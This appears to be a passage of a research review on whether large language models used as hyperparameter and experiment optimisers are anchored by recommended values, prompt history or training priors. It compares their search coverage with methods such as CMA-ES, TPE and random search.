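*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev with an adaptation of an experiment on legal professionals. Before a fixed description of a shoplifting case, the prompt included the sum of two dice that someone had reportedly tossed. Changing the sum changed the average sentence Jev gave, although a dice total is clearly not advice about sentencing. Jev was not careless in general, since it answered nine trick questions correctly in all 500 attempts at each. Qwen3-8B, which followed Jhang's random numbers almost fully, failed in the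 same way.

Newer models did better in a different part of Jhang's study, which used 32 everyday decisions. The models estimated the probability that one of two options was better for the person described. Some prompts said that one option, chosen at random, was the current arrangement or the default. Others said that an adviser had reviewed the person's circumstances and recommended one option. Several of the random labels had small average effects, while the adviser's recommendation shifted the probability by more than five percentage points in every model. The models seem to have been sensitive to the source, but this test was easier than the dice test because they were choosing between two options and had no number to copy.

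A model has to tell good sources from worthless ones and also give each source the right amount of weight. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this weight with coin tosses, for which the correct value is known. They gave nine open-weight models evidence about a coin, either as 64 tosses listed in order or as a one-line summary of the heads and tails counts. They then added new tosses, usually 16, and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses it treated the old evidence as equivalent to. The correct answer is 64 in both cases, because the summary contains everything relevant in the full record.

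The models gave the full record the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model and the wording of the question, and gave the summary the weight of 9 to 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than those with 8 billion. Three of the models reached 58 to 67 when they reasoned in writing before answering, because they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones. Among the newest commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were near 64 for both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73% of the weight it gave the record.

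Li and colleagues also gave models the coin's rate as a report from a source, along with the source's record of accuracy. A sensible reader would immediately discount a report from an unreliable source and abandon it if the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models tested this way, only Qwen3-32B did both. Llama-3.1-8B treated the reported rate as a rule when asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, and 16 new tosses didn't change its answer. It did revise its answer when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

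These results matter for a search because two models can propose the same learning rate but differ in how readily they abandon it. One might drop the recommended 0.0003 after two poor scores, while another might keep it for twenty trials. An anchoring index would not distinguish them, because it measures only their first proposals. A recommended learning rate is also harder to weigh than a coin summary because it seldom comes with the number of runs it was based on.

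### Correct and wrong hints

Most anchoring experiments use numbers that are wrong or irrelevant, so following them can only do harm. Researchers have to include correct numbers too to find out whether following a supplied number is a good policy.

Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mathematics problems with hints about the answer. In one version, the prompt said that a professor, widely recognised as an authority, had given a particular number as the answer. That number was either the correct answer or a distorted version of it. The published accuracies include only responses in the required format, and some hints made Gemini break the format much more often. The table therefore counts correct, properly formatted answers out of all 100 problems in each set, calculated from the published percentages.

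| Problem set | Model | No hint | Correct hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition problems) | GPT-4o | 17 | 46 | 17 |
| AIME | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 67 | 22 |
| GSM-Hard (school problems with awkward numbers) | GPT-4o | 67 | 74 | 72 |
| GSM-Hard | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66 | 84 | 40 |
| MATH-500 (advanced problems) | GPT-4o | 77 | 86 | 74 |
| MATH-500 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86 | 89 | 71 |

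GPT-4o gained from correct hints and lost almost nothing from wrong ones, so the professor's number would help it on average even if the professor was often mistaken. Gemini lost more from wrong hints than it gained from correct ones on every set. On AIME, it gained 17 answers from correct hints and lost 28 from wrong ones, so hints would have to be correct more than 28 / (17 + 28) ≈ 62% of the time to help on average. GPT-4o's advantage disappeared when the hint was an arithmetic expression it had to evaluate. With a wrong four-operator expression, it solved 40 GSM-Hard problems, down from 67.

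Both models are now old, and a model solving a mathematics problem can check a hint. Factual research is closer to engineering practice because the model has to search for scattered evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) asked models 100 difficult questions and let them search a collection of documents. The models received a correct hint, a wrong hint or no hint. The wrong hint was usually an answer the model had given earlier without evidence. Qwen3.5 answered 29% of the questions correctly with no hint, 26% with a wrong hint and 46% with a correct one. Nemotron answered 13%, 19% and 34% correctly under the same three conditions.

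Correct hints therefore helped a good deal. The changes in accuracy after wrong hints are too small to interpret confidently, because Qwen3.5's accuracy went from 29% to 25% when its no-hint runs were repeated. Wrong hints still influenced the answers. Nemotron gave the hinted answer 21% of the time after a wrong hint and 3% of the time without it, but it had been getting most of these questions wrong anyway. Qwen3.5 also failed on more than half the questions even when its prompt contained the correct answer. Collins argues that people more often give algorithmic advice too little weight than too much, and this looks like the same problem.

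In a larger experiment, Pagadala and colleagues turned off search and controlled the evidence. They gave four models passages of varying usefulness and a wrong answer, which earlier text in the conversation stated either tentatively or confidently. The table shows how often the models repeated the wrong answer in cases where they committed to an answer.

| Evidence supplied | After a tentative hint | After a confident hint |
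|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 95% |
| On the topic, but not useful | 59% | 82% |
| Relevant, but without the answer | 30% | 53% |
| Includes the answer | 3% | 9% |

The precision formula correctly predicts the direction of both patterns. Better evidence reduces the weight on the hint, and a more confident source increases it. The first row exaggerates the hint's influence, because a model without evidence would often have repeated its own earlier answer anyway. The bottom right cell averages over a large difference between models. Nemotron repeated the confident wrong answer 28% of the time even when its passages contained the correct one, while the other three models did so 3% of the time or less.

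On balance, this evidence supports a moderate version of the view. Capable models usually respond in the right direction to knowledge, evidence and sources, so a high anchoring index on an unfamiliar quantity is weak evidence of a bias. But the size of the response is often wrong, and the dice result shows that some models respond to numbers that deserve no weight.

### Why a good estimate can lead to a poor search

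A model could weigh every recommendation perfectly and still search badly. An estimator has to give one answer and should minimize its expected error, whereas a search can try many configurations and keep the best, so a failed configuration uses up only one trial. If a model answers each of twenty requests with its best estimate of the ideal learning rate, all twenty answers may be sensible and nearly identical, and the trials after the first few will add little information.

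The upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus of κσ to each estimated score μ, shows how the two tasks differ. A good recommendation is a reason to raise μ for configurations near the recommended value, but it does little to reduce σ for distant configurations, which nobody has tried on this task.

Suppose the recommended learning rate has an estimated accuracy of 0.90 with an uncertainty of 0.03, and a distant one has an estimate of 0.84 with an uncertainty of 0.06. With κ = 1.5, the totals are 0.945 and 0.93, so the search begins with the recommendation. Suppose a few trials near it then confirm the estimate of 0.90 and reduce the uncertainty to 0.01. The total for the recommended region falls to 0.915, and the search moves to the distant one. In general, the distant configuration wins when

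κ > (μ_near − μ_far) / (σ_far − σ_near),

and in this example the threshold falls from 2 to 1.2 as the trials accumulate. Confirming that a recommendation is good thus weakens the case for testing it again.

A defender can answer that some distant values aren't worth a trial. For the ignorant model in the earlier example, a best learning rate of 0.01 or more would be over five standard deviations from its new estimate, a chance of about one in ten million. That figure depends entirely on the assumption that the recommendation is accurate to within a factor of two. Suppose the model assigns a 10% chance that the recommendation was meant for a different kind of network and is irrelevant to this one. If it is irrelevant, the model should return to its original estimate, which gives learning rates of 0.01 or more a probability of 13%. The overall chance is then about 1.3%, which is still low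 but could justify one trial out of fifty.

In practice, too, a hint can change a model's answer without narrowing its search. In the document searches by Pagadala and colleagues, wrong hints pulled some of Qwen3.5's final answers towards the hint without noticeably changing where it looked. They compared the first 50 pages retrieved in different runs, using a measure of how little two sets overlap. The difference was 63.9% between a run with a wrong hint and one without, and 63.8% between two runs without hints. A numerical search might behave differently, because the value being considered is also the next one to try.

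A stronger defence of staying close is that many searches are short. If each trial means training a large network, the evaluation budget may be five or ten runs. Imagine that refining the recommended configuration adds 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on the first trial and half as much on each later one, so the total gain can never exceed 0.8 points. Each exploratory trial has a 5% chance of finding a region that is 3 points better. The expected gains from spending the whole budget on one or the other are:

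| Trials | Refining only | Exploring only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.92 |

With five trials or fewer, refining is better than exploring. With six, they are about equal, and with twenty, exploring gains more than twice as much. A seed configuration strengthens the case for refining in a short search, because its measured score reduces doubt about whether the recommendation applies. In the rule, κ should be smaller when the budget is short, because fewer trials remain to use what an exploratory trial reveals. On the last trial, exploring a new region helps only if that trial produces the best score.

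This defence implies that an LLM optimiser with good reasons for staying near the recommended 0.0003 would search more widely if the prompt allowed fifty trials than if it allowed five, and more widely still if the recommendation came from an unrelated task. If it searched the same narrow range in every case, the recommendation's value as evidence would not explain its behaviour.

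## The view that narrow search comes from the model itself

Leaving out the recommendation is an easy way to check whether it causes a narrow search. If the model still tries only a small part of the range, the recommendation can't be the whole cause and may not be a cause at all. Several groups of researchers have run searches without a recommendation, and most found that LLM optimisers settle on a region early and then refine it.

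### Hidden functions and fifty trials

Redko and colleagues asked three open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) to minimise functions without showing them the formulas. The prompt included the bounds, the trial number, the best loss so far, a list of earlier trials and an instruction to propose a point the model hadn't tried. It contained no recommended value, default or numerical sample answer.

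Each run lasted 50 trials. The Functions set had 100 problems that used random combinations of powers, sines and cosines in two variables. In the 100 problems of the Physical set, the model had to recover two hidden constants of a simple system, such as a spring or a pendulum, from 20 points on the system's response curve. The other 96 problems came from BBOB, a standard benchmark, with 48 in two dimensions and 48 in five.

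The researchers compared the plain LLM with CMA-ES and with two methods that combine a model with a search procedure. In Centaur, CMA-ES suggests each point, the model may override it, and CMA-ES updates on the result either way. In the tree search, the software arranges the trials as branches, picks one using a rule that favours rarely visited branches, and prompts the model to extend it. The results in the table are averages over the three models.

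| Problems | LLM wins–losses: CMA-ES | Centaur | Tree search | Coverage: LLM | CMA-ES | Centaur | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 82–18 | 81–19 | 87–13 | 35.3% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 96.4% |
| Physical | 40–60 | 33–67 | 54–46 | 21.6% | 71.2% | 70.0% | 96.3% |
| BBOB, two dimensions | 26–22 | 23–25 | 29–19 | 26.2% | 37.1% | 34.6% | 83.4% |
| BBOB, five dimensions | 13–35 | 10–38 | 25–23 | 19.6% | 41.1% | 49.8% | 78.8% |

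The LLM had the lowest average coverage on every set. On the physical problems, its normalised trajectory length was 0.68, compared with 0.17 for CMA-ES, so its runs kept moving in roughly one direction without getting far. They reached their best result at trial 46 on average, which suggests that many were still making small improvements when the trials ran out.

This didn't always hurt. The LLM beat CMA-ES on 82 of the 100 Functions problems, probably because those problems have many good answers. Their loss is the absolute value of a formula, so it is zero along a curve wherever the formula changes sign. A search that moves steadily downhill has a good chance of reaching such a curve. The physical problems have isolated optima, and a search that starts in the wrong direction can miss them.

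How narrowly a model searched also depended on the problem set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered 70.9% of the space on Functions, well above CMA-ES, but only 14.4% on the physical problems. Each figure is an average over 100 problems, so a few stray proposals are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

More trials didn't help the model much. On the five-dimensional problems, doubling the budget to 100 raised gpt-oss-120b's coverage from 11.8% to 17.1%, while CMA-ES went from 41.1% to 66.2%. This isn't quite the test proposed for the rational defence of staying close. That defence predicts wider search when the budget is larger, but the model couldn't tell how large its budget was, because the prompt gave the trial number and not how many trials remained.

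### Ten random points

A model's own proposals fill its history, so a cluster of proposals could come from following the best point, following the latest one, or a habit of naming similar numbers. To separate these causes, Redko and colleagues replaced the history with ten random points in a square, along with their evaluated results, and asked each model for five more points. They used two prompts, identical except that one ended with an instruction to optimise like Bayesian optimisation.

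In all six combinations of model and prompt, the next proposal was closer to the incumbent, the best of the ten points, than to any other point. A proposal that ignored the scores would do this only about one time in ten. The models' written reasoning fits this behaviour, since it describes estimating a gradient by making small changes around the best point. Instructing the models to behave like a Bayesian optimiser made no visible difference, although a real one would have placed some value on exploring the empty parts of the square.

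The prompt may have encouraged this a little. It didn't mark which of the ten points was best, but it gave the current best loss on its own line, which singles out one entry in the list.

### Defaults from training

Training can also lead a model to favour a value that isn't in the prompt. Redko and colleagues had two models write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, for inputs of ten different sizes. Each kernel needs a setting for how many threads work together, and the best number depends on the input size. For one kernel, a convolution combined with several other operations, about 80% of the programs used 256 threads. The models kept to the same few settings across sizes, even when the prompt ended by naming the size as the main target. For the convolution, this added at most 3% to the running time in the sizes tested. For a different kernel, a large softmax, 256 threads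 took 1.76 times as long as 1,024.

The prompt template has an optional slot for a worked example of a kernel. If the researchers filled it, the example may well have contained a thread count, in which case part of this habit could be ordinary anchoring to that number.

A study of laboratory experiments separates training from the prompt more cleanly. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments from seven datasets whose results were already known. In one, an experiment consisted of a ligand, a base, a solvent, a temperature and a concentration. There were 1,728 combinations, and the model chose five at a time until it had tried 50. Every prompt came in three versions with progressively less chemistry:

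- The default version named the real chemicals and described their properties.
- The alias version kept the descriptions but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1".
- The blind version removed the chemistry altogether and presented the choice as one among things like cars, animals and trees.

The best of the 12 ligands in this reaction is the obscure CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 used it in 48.5% of its experiments in the blind version, 22.3% in the alias version and 5.6% in the default version. Choosing at random would have given 8.3%. When the model had the real names, it used a much better known ligand, X-Phos, 63.3% of the time, up from 12.3% in the blind version. The prompt listed both ligands without recommending either. X-Phos appears 435 times in two large collections of training text, while CgMe-PPh appears in neither.

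This was an extreme case. Qwen3.5 had a milder form of the same preference, and the other three models had no clear preference. Chemical knowledge helped slightly on average across all the datasets. But the example shows that a prior can act much like a recommended value, and someone who saw only the default runs would have had trouble telling the two apart.

A prior can also override a value that the prompt supplies. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, had Claude Opus 4.6 choose settings for fine-tuning a small language model, starting from a seed configuration with a learning rate of 0.00002. All three runs ended between 0.0002 and 0.0003, at least ten times the seed value. TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation, settled on 0.00033. Such a large change makes a strong pull towards the seed unlikely, but Li didn't vary the seed, so the runs can't rule out a small one.

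Li found a different kind of narrow region, one that nothing in the prompt had recommended, when Opus tuned XGBoost, a program that builds many decision trees, on census data. The runs converged on trees 5 to 7 levels deep with moderate values for most other settings. Li also ran three copies in parallel and told them to search in different directions, but they converged on the same region. CMA-ES found an equally good configuration outside that region, with a depth of 8 and an unusually high penalty on adding branches.

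### Staying close to earlier experiments

Training can't explain all of the narrowness, because the models in the biochemical study also searched narrowly in the blind version, where their knowledge of chemistry was useless. Akke and colleagues measured this with a score for novelty:

novelty = (components that differ from the most similar earlier experiment) / (total components).

A proposal that copies an earlier five-part experiment and changes only the solvent has a novelty of 0.2. Novelty tends to fall as the history of experiments grows, so the researchers subtracted the novelty of a random untried experiment from that of each proposal. A score of 0 therefore means that a proposal is as novel as a random choice.

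Models that reasoned before answering scored about −0.30 in the default version and −0.28 in the blind version. A statistical method that always picked the highest predicted result scored about −0.25, and one that used an upper-confidence-bound rule scored about −0.15. Akke and colleagues use the term "context-stickiness" for the models' tendency to make choices that cluster around experiments already in the prompt.

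They also estimated how the models traded predicted results against uncertainty. For each experiment x, a statistical model supplied a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), both put on standard scales. The researchers then found the values of V and U that best fitted the models' choices under the rule

probability of choosing x ∝ exp(Vμ(x) + Uσ(x)).

The ratio U/V plays the same role as κ in the upper-confidence-bound rule. In the blind version, V was about 2.3 and U about −2.8, which gives a κ of roughly −1.2. The negative value means the models tended to avoid uncertain options.

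According to a second model that read the models' written reasoning, 92% of it mentioned exploration. But how much a model planned to explore in a given round did not correlate with how novel its choice was. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models try to explore but are bad at finding where an experiment would be informative.

If narrow search comes from the model itself, telling models to explore should do little. The researchers tested this by adding an instruction to every round to consider all the candidates and how they might "reduce uncertainty in the search space for following cycles". Novelty, the rarity of the chosen options and the rate at which new options entered the search each changed by about 0.01 at most. However, the researchers tried only one wording, and it was mild because it asked the models to consider untried candidates without telling them to test any.

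Taking the earlier experiments out of the prompt had a larger effect. In this test, the models had a statistical tool that could learn from all the results, so they could still draw on those results without seeing the list. Novelty rose by about 0.05 for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, which closed roughly a sixth of their shortfall. Their aversion to uncertainty fell by about half in the blind version. The quality of the experiments they found didn't change detectably.

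This result is evidence against the view that narrow search comes from the model itself. When the researchers removed values from the prompt but kept the model and the task the same, the search widened. The models also revised their estimates of which options were best by more than the new data justified, whereas a model dominated by its prior would have revised them too little. At least some of the narrowness therefore came from the prompt, even though it contained no recommendation.

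### Variations on one idea

Coverage can also miss a kind of narrowness, because configurations may differ in their details and share the same underlying design. Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, call such a design a principle. In a search for drug-like molecules, for example, a principle might be to keep a particular core structure and vary what is attached to it. They count principles with the formula

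effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p),

where p is the share of the best candidates that use each principle. If 49 of 50 molecules have one core and the last has another, the effective number is 1.10, which reflects the concentration better than a plain count of two.

They looked for runs that had harmfully collapsed onto a few principles. A run counted as strong evidence of this if it was far behind a known good solution, had a low effective number, and had stopped improving with at least 30% of its budget left. Of 161 runs on molecules, networks and graphics kernels, 55.3% met all the conditions and another 23% met some of them. In the molecule runs with the four main models, the effective number of cores fell from around 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6, though the molecules still looked moderately diverse by a standard chemical measure.

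Part of this fall has little to do with language models. The count covers only the 50 best molecules found so far, and the best solutions to a problem often resemble each other. The surrounding software also selects which candidates go back into the prompt, and any method that keeps the best candidates will tend to concentrate on similar ones.

The kernel runs show how a model can pass over a better approach. When the first version of a new approach was faster than the best kernel so far, the model tried dozens more kernels of that type. When the first version was slower, it tried only a handful. The approach used by human experts nearly always started out slower, so whether the model matched the experts depended on whether it kept working on that approach. Ran and colleagues observed this pattern but didn't test its cause experimentally, so the model may also have made few attempts at weak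 approaches because they were hard to improve.

A model searches most narrowly when it tries the same thing again. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a budget of 60 noisy measurements to find a good protein-like sequence among 160,000. Only 7% of the sequences worked, and the simulator rejected orders for the rest. The table shows how often models measured a sequence they had already ordered, on an artificial landscape whose values are known exactly.

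| Model or method | Share of measurements spent on repeats |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% |
| Two simple scripted rules | 24% and 38% |

Some repetition is sensible when measurements are noisy, because a high reading may be luck. But when Karim and Keon removed the noise, so that a second reading could add no information, the top three models still spent at least half of their measurements on repeats. These models seem to have had trouble generating new sequences to test. Giving them a list of ten untried sequences cut their repeats sharply, while an organized summary of their results or a description of the landscape changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points.

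Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It measured many sequences once and often chose a final answer that had scored well by luck. All five models ended with worse answers than the scripted rules on this landscape. A tendency to search narrowly is therefore common in language models, but the difference between 14% and 94% is too large to support a claim about all of them.

### When narrowing is a good sign

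A search may also narrow because the model has found a solution worth refining. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on eight tasks, such as planning short routes and discovering equations. All models began each task with the same set of solutions. Over 30 rounds, the software gave the models good solutions from earlier rounds and asked for ten improved ones each time.

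Searches that produced more novel solutions didn't end with better results. The best predictor of a run's final result was how often it found a new best solution, usually one only slightly better than the last. This explained about twice as much of the variation as the model's ability to solve the task without searching. Good optimisers gradually concentrated on a promising region, while weak ones kept drifting. On a route through 60 cities, Mistral-7B kept producing novel solutions but rarely turned them into improvements. Novelty did help once a search had concentrated on a good region.

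The models are old (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the strongest), and the study compares language models only with each other. It can therefore show that local search beats aimless variety, but not that it beats classical methods such as CMA-ES. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since it makes sense to keep searching a good region once a run has found one.

These results are compatible with those of Redko and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Zhang and colleagues found that good searches narrow over time. Coverage counts every proposal in a run, including the early ones, so a search that explored widely for 20 trials and then narrowed would still have high coverage. Average coverage of 21.6% on the physical problems means the models mostly skipped this early exploration.

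Two of the tasks used by Ran and colleagues confirm that concentration can be harmless. In one, the model had to pick the four dolphins in a network of 62 whose average state best tracked the whole group, and the researchers found the optimum by checking every combination. None of the 25 runs counted as collapsed, and the average errors were within about 5% of the optimum. In the other task, all 25 runs produced kernels that took less than half as long as the expert version, and 24 of them had concentrated on at most two approaches.

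Li goes further and recommends greedy search as the default. A greedy search accepts a new configuration only if it beats the incumbent. The alternative Li tested, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse one in the hope of reaching a better region later, with probability

exp((new score − old score) / T).

The temperature T falls every round. In the XGBoost task, it started at 0.0005 and shrank by 30% each round, so a 0.0001 drop in the score had an 82% chance of being accepted in the first round and a 0.7% chance in the tenth.

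Greedy search and annealing both averaged 0.931 on the accuracy measure, but the greedy runs needed about 13 evaluations and the annealed runs needed 28. Li attributes this to the model proposing configurations from such a small region that annealing has nothing different to explore. With three runs per method, only large differences would have been detectable. The annealed runs also seldom accepted a worse configuration, so they are weak evidence of what Opus would have done if the software had moved the incumbent to a very different configuration.

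### Greed and anchoring can look alike

That last question matters because the incumbent, the best configuration so far, is itself a number in the prompt. A model that refines the incumbent and a model that drifts towards any number in its prompt will often propose the same thing. If an engineer's default of 0.0003 is tried first and scores well, both models stay near it. Rodrigues and colleagues' runs are ambiguous in this way because they all began from one default.

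The searches without a recommendation don't establish whether narrow search comes from the model itself. They had no comparison runs with a recommendation, so they can't show how much one would have added to the narrowing. Their prompts were also full of numbers after the first trial.

Scores can help separate the two explanations, because greed depends on them and anchoring doesn't. In the test with ten random points, the proposals went to the best point rather than the most recent, so the scores evidently mattered. Other evidence is mixed. Karim and Keon describe a 2025 experiment in which Gupta, Hartford and Liu shuffled the measured results among the candidates in a model's history, and its performance hardly changed. Akke and colleagues suggest that the model was sticking to the listed candidates regardless of their results, and shuffling doesn't change which candidates are listed. But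 when Wainrib and colleagues used data from a real gene-editing screen, they found that shuffling removed the benefit of feedback.

A more direct experiment would add one value to an otherwise fixed history and vary what the prompt says about it. For example, the history could contain ten learning rates with their scores, and the added value could be 0.007. The familiar 0.0003 would be a poor choice because a model may favour it anyway. The table gives the expected change in the model's next proposal, compared with the same prompt without 0.007.

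| How 0.007 appears in the prompt | Greedy search | Anchoring | Habit from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a trial with the best score | Towards 0.007 | Towards 0.007 | No change |
| As a trial with the worst score | Away, or no change | Towards 0.007 | No change |
| As an irrelevant number with no score | No change | Towards 0.007 | No change |

Ordinary searches mostly produce the first situation, where greed and anchoring predict the same thing. The second situation is the most informative, because a bad result at 0.007 is a reason to avoid that value. If proposals still moved closer to 0.007, and moved closer to 0.00002 when the researcher used that number instead, neither greed nor good use of evidence would explain it. A real model might combine all three tendencies, and the sizes of the changes would then show how much each contributes.

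The first proposal after the change would show only a shift. To measure narrowing, the researcher would have to run each search to its full budget and compare coverage with and without the recommended value. If coverage on something like the physical problems were 22% without the recommendation and 20% with it, the recommendation would explain very little of the narrowness. If coverage fell from 22% to 5%, the recommendation would be further narrowing an already narrow search.

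## Whether a good starting value keeps a model from finding a better one

A search that covers only 5% of the range loses nothing if the best setting lies inside that 5%. But a recommended value can be correct for the configuration someone tested and still lead a search away from the best configuration, because the best value of one setting often depends on the others. The best learning rate, for instance, usually changes with the batch size.

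Take a loss that depends on two settings, x and y:

loss = (x − y)² + 0.1(y − 3)².

The first term penalises the difference between x and y, and the second penalises the distance of y from 3. Suppose the default for y is 0. An engineer who tunes x with y at its default will find that x = 0 is best, with a loss of 0.9, and will recommend it. A model that accepts this advice and tunes only y minimises y² + 0.1(y − 3)², which is lowest at y = 0.6 / 2.2 ≈ 0.27, where the loss is about 0.82. The best configuration is x = y = 3, where the loss is 0.

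| x | y | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

Raising either setting to 1 alone makes the loss worse, but raising both cuts it by more than half. A model that changes one setting at a time would conclude from the second and third rows that the defaults are good. It could still move away from the defaults by alternating between the settings, tuning y perfectly, then x, then y again. But each round divides the loss by only 1.21, so getting from 0.9 to below 0.09 would take 13 rounds, each with several trials.

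Some software encourages this way of searching. Naphade, Bansal and Pareek (2025), in *Small LLMs with Expert Blocks Are Good Enough for Hyperparamter Tuning*, built an optimiser that instructs a model to pick the most impactful hyperparameter and adjust only that one. Models can also impose the restriction on themselves. In one of Ran and colleagues' tasks, the model had to choose five nodes whose average state tracks a network of 217. The optimiser saved notes on what had worked for later in the search, and some included advice to keep node 143 fixed. That may have been good advice given the other four nodes at the time. The four main models ended with average errors about three to six times that of a published solution.

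### Adding correct information to the prompt

The direct way to test whether a correct recommendation helps or harms a search is to run the search with and without it. No published experiment appears to do this with a single recommended value and measure how widely the model then searches. Two recent studies come close by adding other kinds of correct information.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three artificial functions of 12 unnamed variables, only four of which affected the result. The model could write and run code before each proposal. Its average score was 0.685 with no hints. When the prompt correctly identified the four variables and described the local shape of the function, the score rose to 0.872, and either hint alone gave a smaller gain. When the prompt named the wrong variables, the score was 0.682, about the same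 as with no hints, presumably because the model could check the information against the results.

The score makes it hard to tell whether a hint ever kept the model from something better. It is

score = 0.7 × (average of the best result so far, over all trials) + 0.3 × (final best result),

with results on a scale from 0 to 1. Imagine a search that finds a result of 0.85 on its first trial and never improves. It scores 0.85. A search that climbs steadily from 0 to a perfect 1 scores about 0.65, so the measure prefers the search that got stuck. This is reasonable for an engineer who might have to stop at any moment, but it can't separate a faster search from one that ends in a better place. The hints were also about which variables to vary, whereas a recommended learning rate suggests where to set one.

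Ran and colleagues gave models something closer to a recommendation, describing the design strategy behind the best known solutions but not the solutions themselves. In the search for drug-like molecules, the recommendation raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's average best score from 4.00 to 4.70, which matches the best known molecule, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 3.98 to 4.62. GPT-5.4 improved less, reaching 4.26, and Qwen3.5 slipped from 4.09 to 4.02. So for two of the four models, the search got stuck without the recommendation. One explanation for such cases, offered in *When Context Hurts* (2026), is that supplied context can pull agents away from a default on which they would otherwise all converge.

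A correct hint did worse on the graphics kernels. Ran and colleagues tested three strengths of hint, used from the start of the search. They divided the running time without the hint by the running time with it, so a figure above 1 means the hint helped.

| Hint | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| A warning that the search may have settled too early | 1.169 |
| The name of the experts' strategy | 0.833 |
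| The experts' strategy with an outline of how to implement it | 1.067 |

When the hint named the experts' strategy, kernels took about 20% longer to run on average than with no hint. Of 46 runs, 14 improved and 21 got worse. Kernels were fastest on average with the vaguest hint, which recommended nothing in particular. This resembles the two-setting example, because the experts' strategy is fast only when combined with many other choices. Ran and colleagues found that a hint could lead a model to adopt the strategy without producing a fast version of it.

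The ranking of the hints is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers gave the hints partway through a search, the detailed outline improved 16 of 41 runs and the vague warning improved 12, even though the outline's average ratio was lower.

### A default worth 88.7%

Far more studies start a search from a default, but they usually give every run the same one. In the most careful of these, Rodrigues and colleagues asked why LLM optimisers seem to find good configurations so quickly. They ran the search with five random seeds on each of eight tabular datasets, such as records of customers who did or didn't cancel a service. The search space included four types of classifier, and the main LLM was Claude Haiku.

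The table gives the best cross-validation accuracy so far, averaged over datasets and seeds. Cross-validation repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest. TPE is the form of Bayesian optimisation that Li also used.

| Evaluations | Default only | Haiku, starting from the default | Random search | TPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
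| 5 | 88.7% | 89.0% | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| 12 | 88.7% | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| 40 | 88.7% | – | 90.0% | 90.1% |

Haiku's apparent lead of two to five points after one evaluation comes from the default, which the software had evaluated before calling the model. Haiku's own proposals added 0.40 points over the whole search. On test data that the search had not used, they gave no improvement over the default (a difference of −0.01 points).

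For a fair comparison, random search should also start from the default. Its draws don't depend on earlier results, so Rodrigues and colleagues could calculate exactly what it would have achieved with that start. At each point, they took the higher of the default's score and the best random score so far. Haiku was 0.20 points ahead of this seeded version after two evaluations, level with it after five and 0.37 points behind after twelve. The same calculation is only approximate for TPE, because a real TPE run would have used the default's score to choose its next proposals.

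This control shows that Haiku's early lead came from the default, but not whether the default also held Haiku back. Haiku later fell behind random draws, which would be expected if the default had narrowed its search, but also if Haiku searches narrowly from any starting point.

A shared start doesn't always favour classical search. Chen and colleagues gave all methods the same initial results, and on hyperparameter problems a plain LLM optimiser scored 0.519, compared with 0.432 for Bayesian optimisation and 0.273 for random search. Early progress raises this score, which may explain part of the difference. Jain and Linares tuned a controller for docking spacecraft with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with random search, starting both from the same configuration. The model found a controller that met the safety constraint, but the random search never did.

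### One dataset where the model got stuck

The strongest sign that a default can keep a model from finding a better configuration comes from the "vehicle" dataset, where the default is far from the best one available. Rodrigues and colleagues ran seven models on it, and the table shows accuracy on unused test data.

| Model or method | Accuracy on "vehicle" |
|---|---|
| Default configuration | 73.5% |
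| Random search | 82.4% |
| TPE | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 82.0% |
| GPT-5-chat | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.2% |

Haiku scored 73.3% in the main experiment, slightly below the default it started from. The models had 12 evaluations and the classical methods had 40, but extending Haiku's runs to 40 evaluations didn't help. Its cross-validation accuracy stayed at 76.1%.

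Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max matched random search within their 12 proposals. Their prompts included the same default as the other models' prompts, so seeing a default and its score doesn't keep every model from doing as well as random search. GPT-5-chat, which Rodrigues and colleagues also class as a frontier model, improved by less than two points, so general capability doesn't explain which models did.

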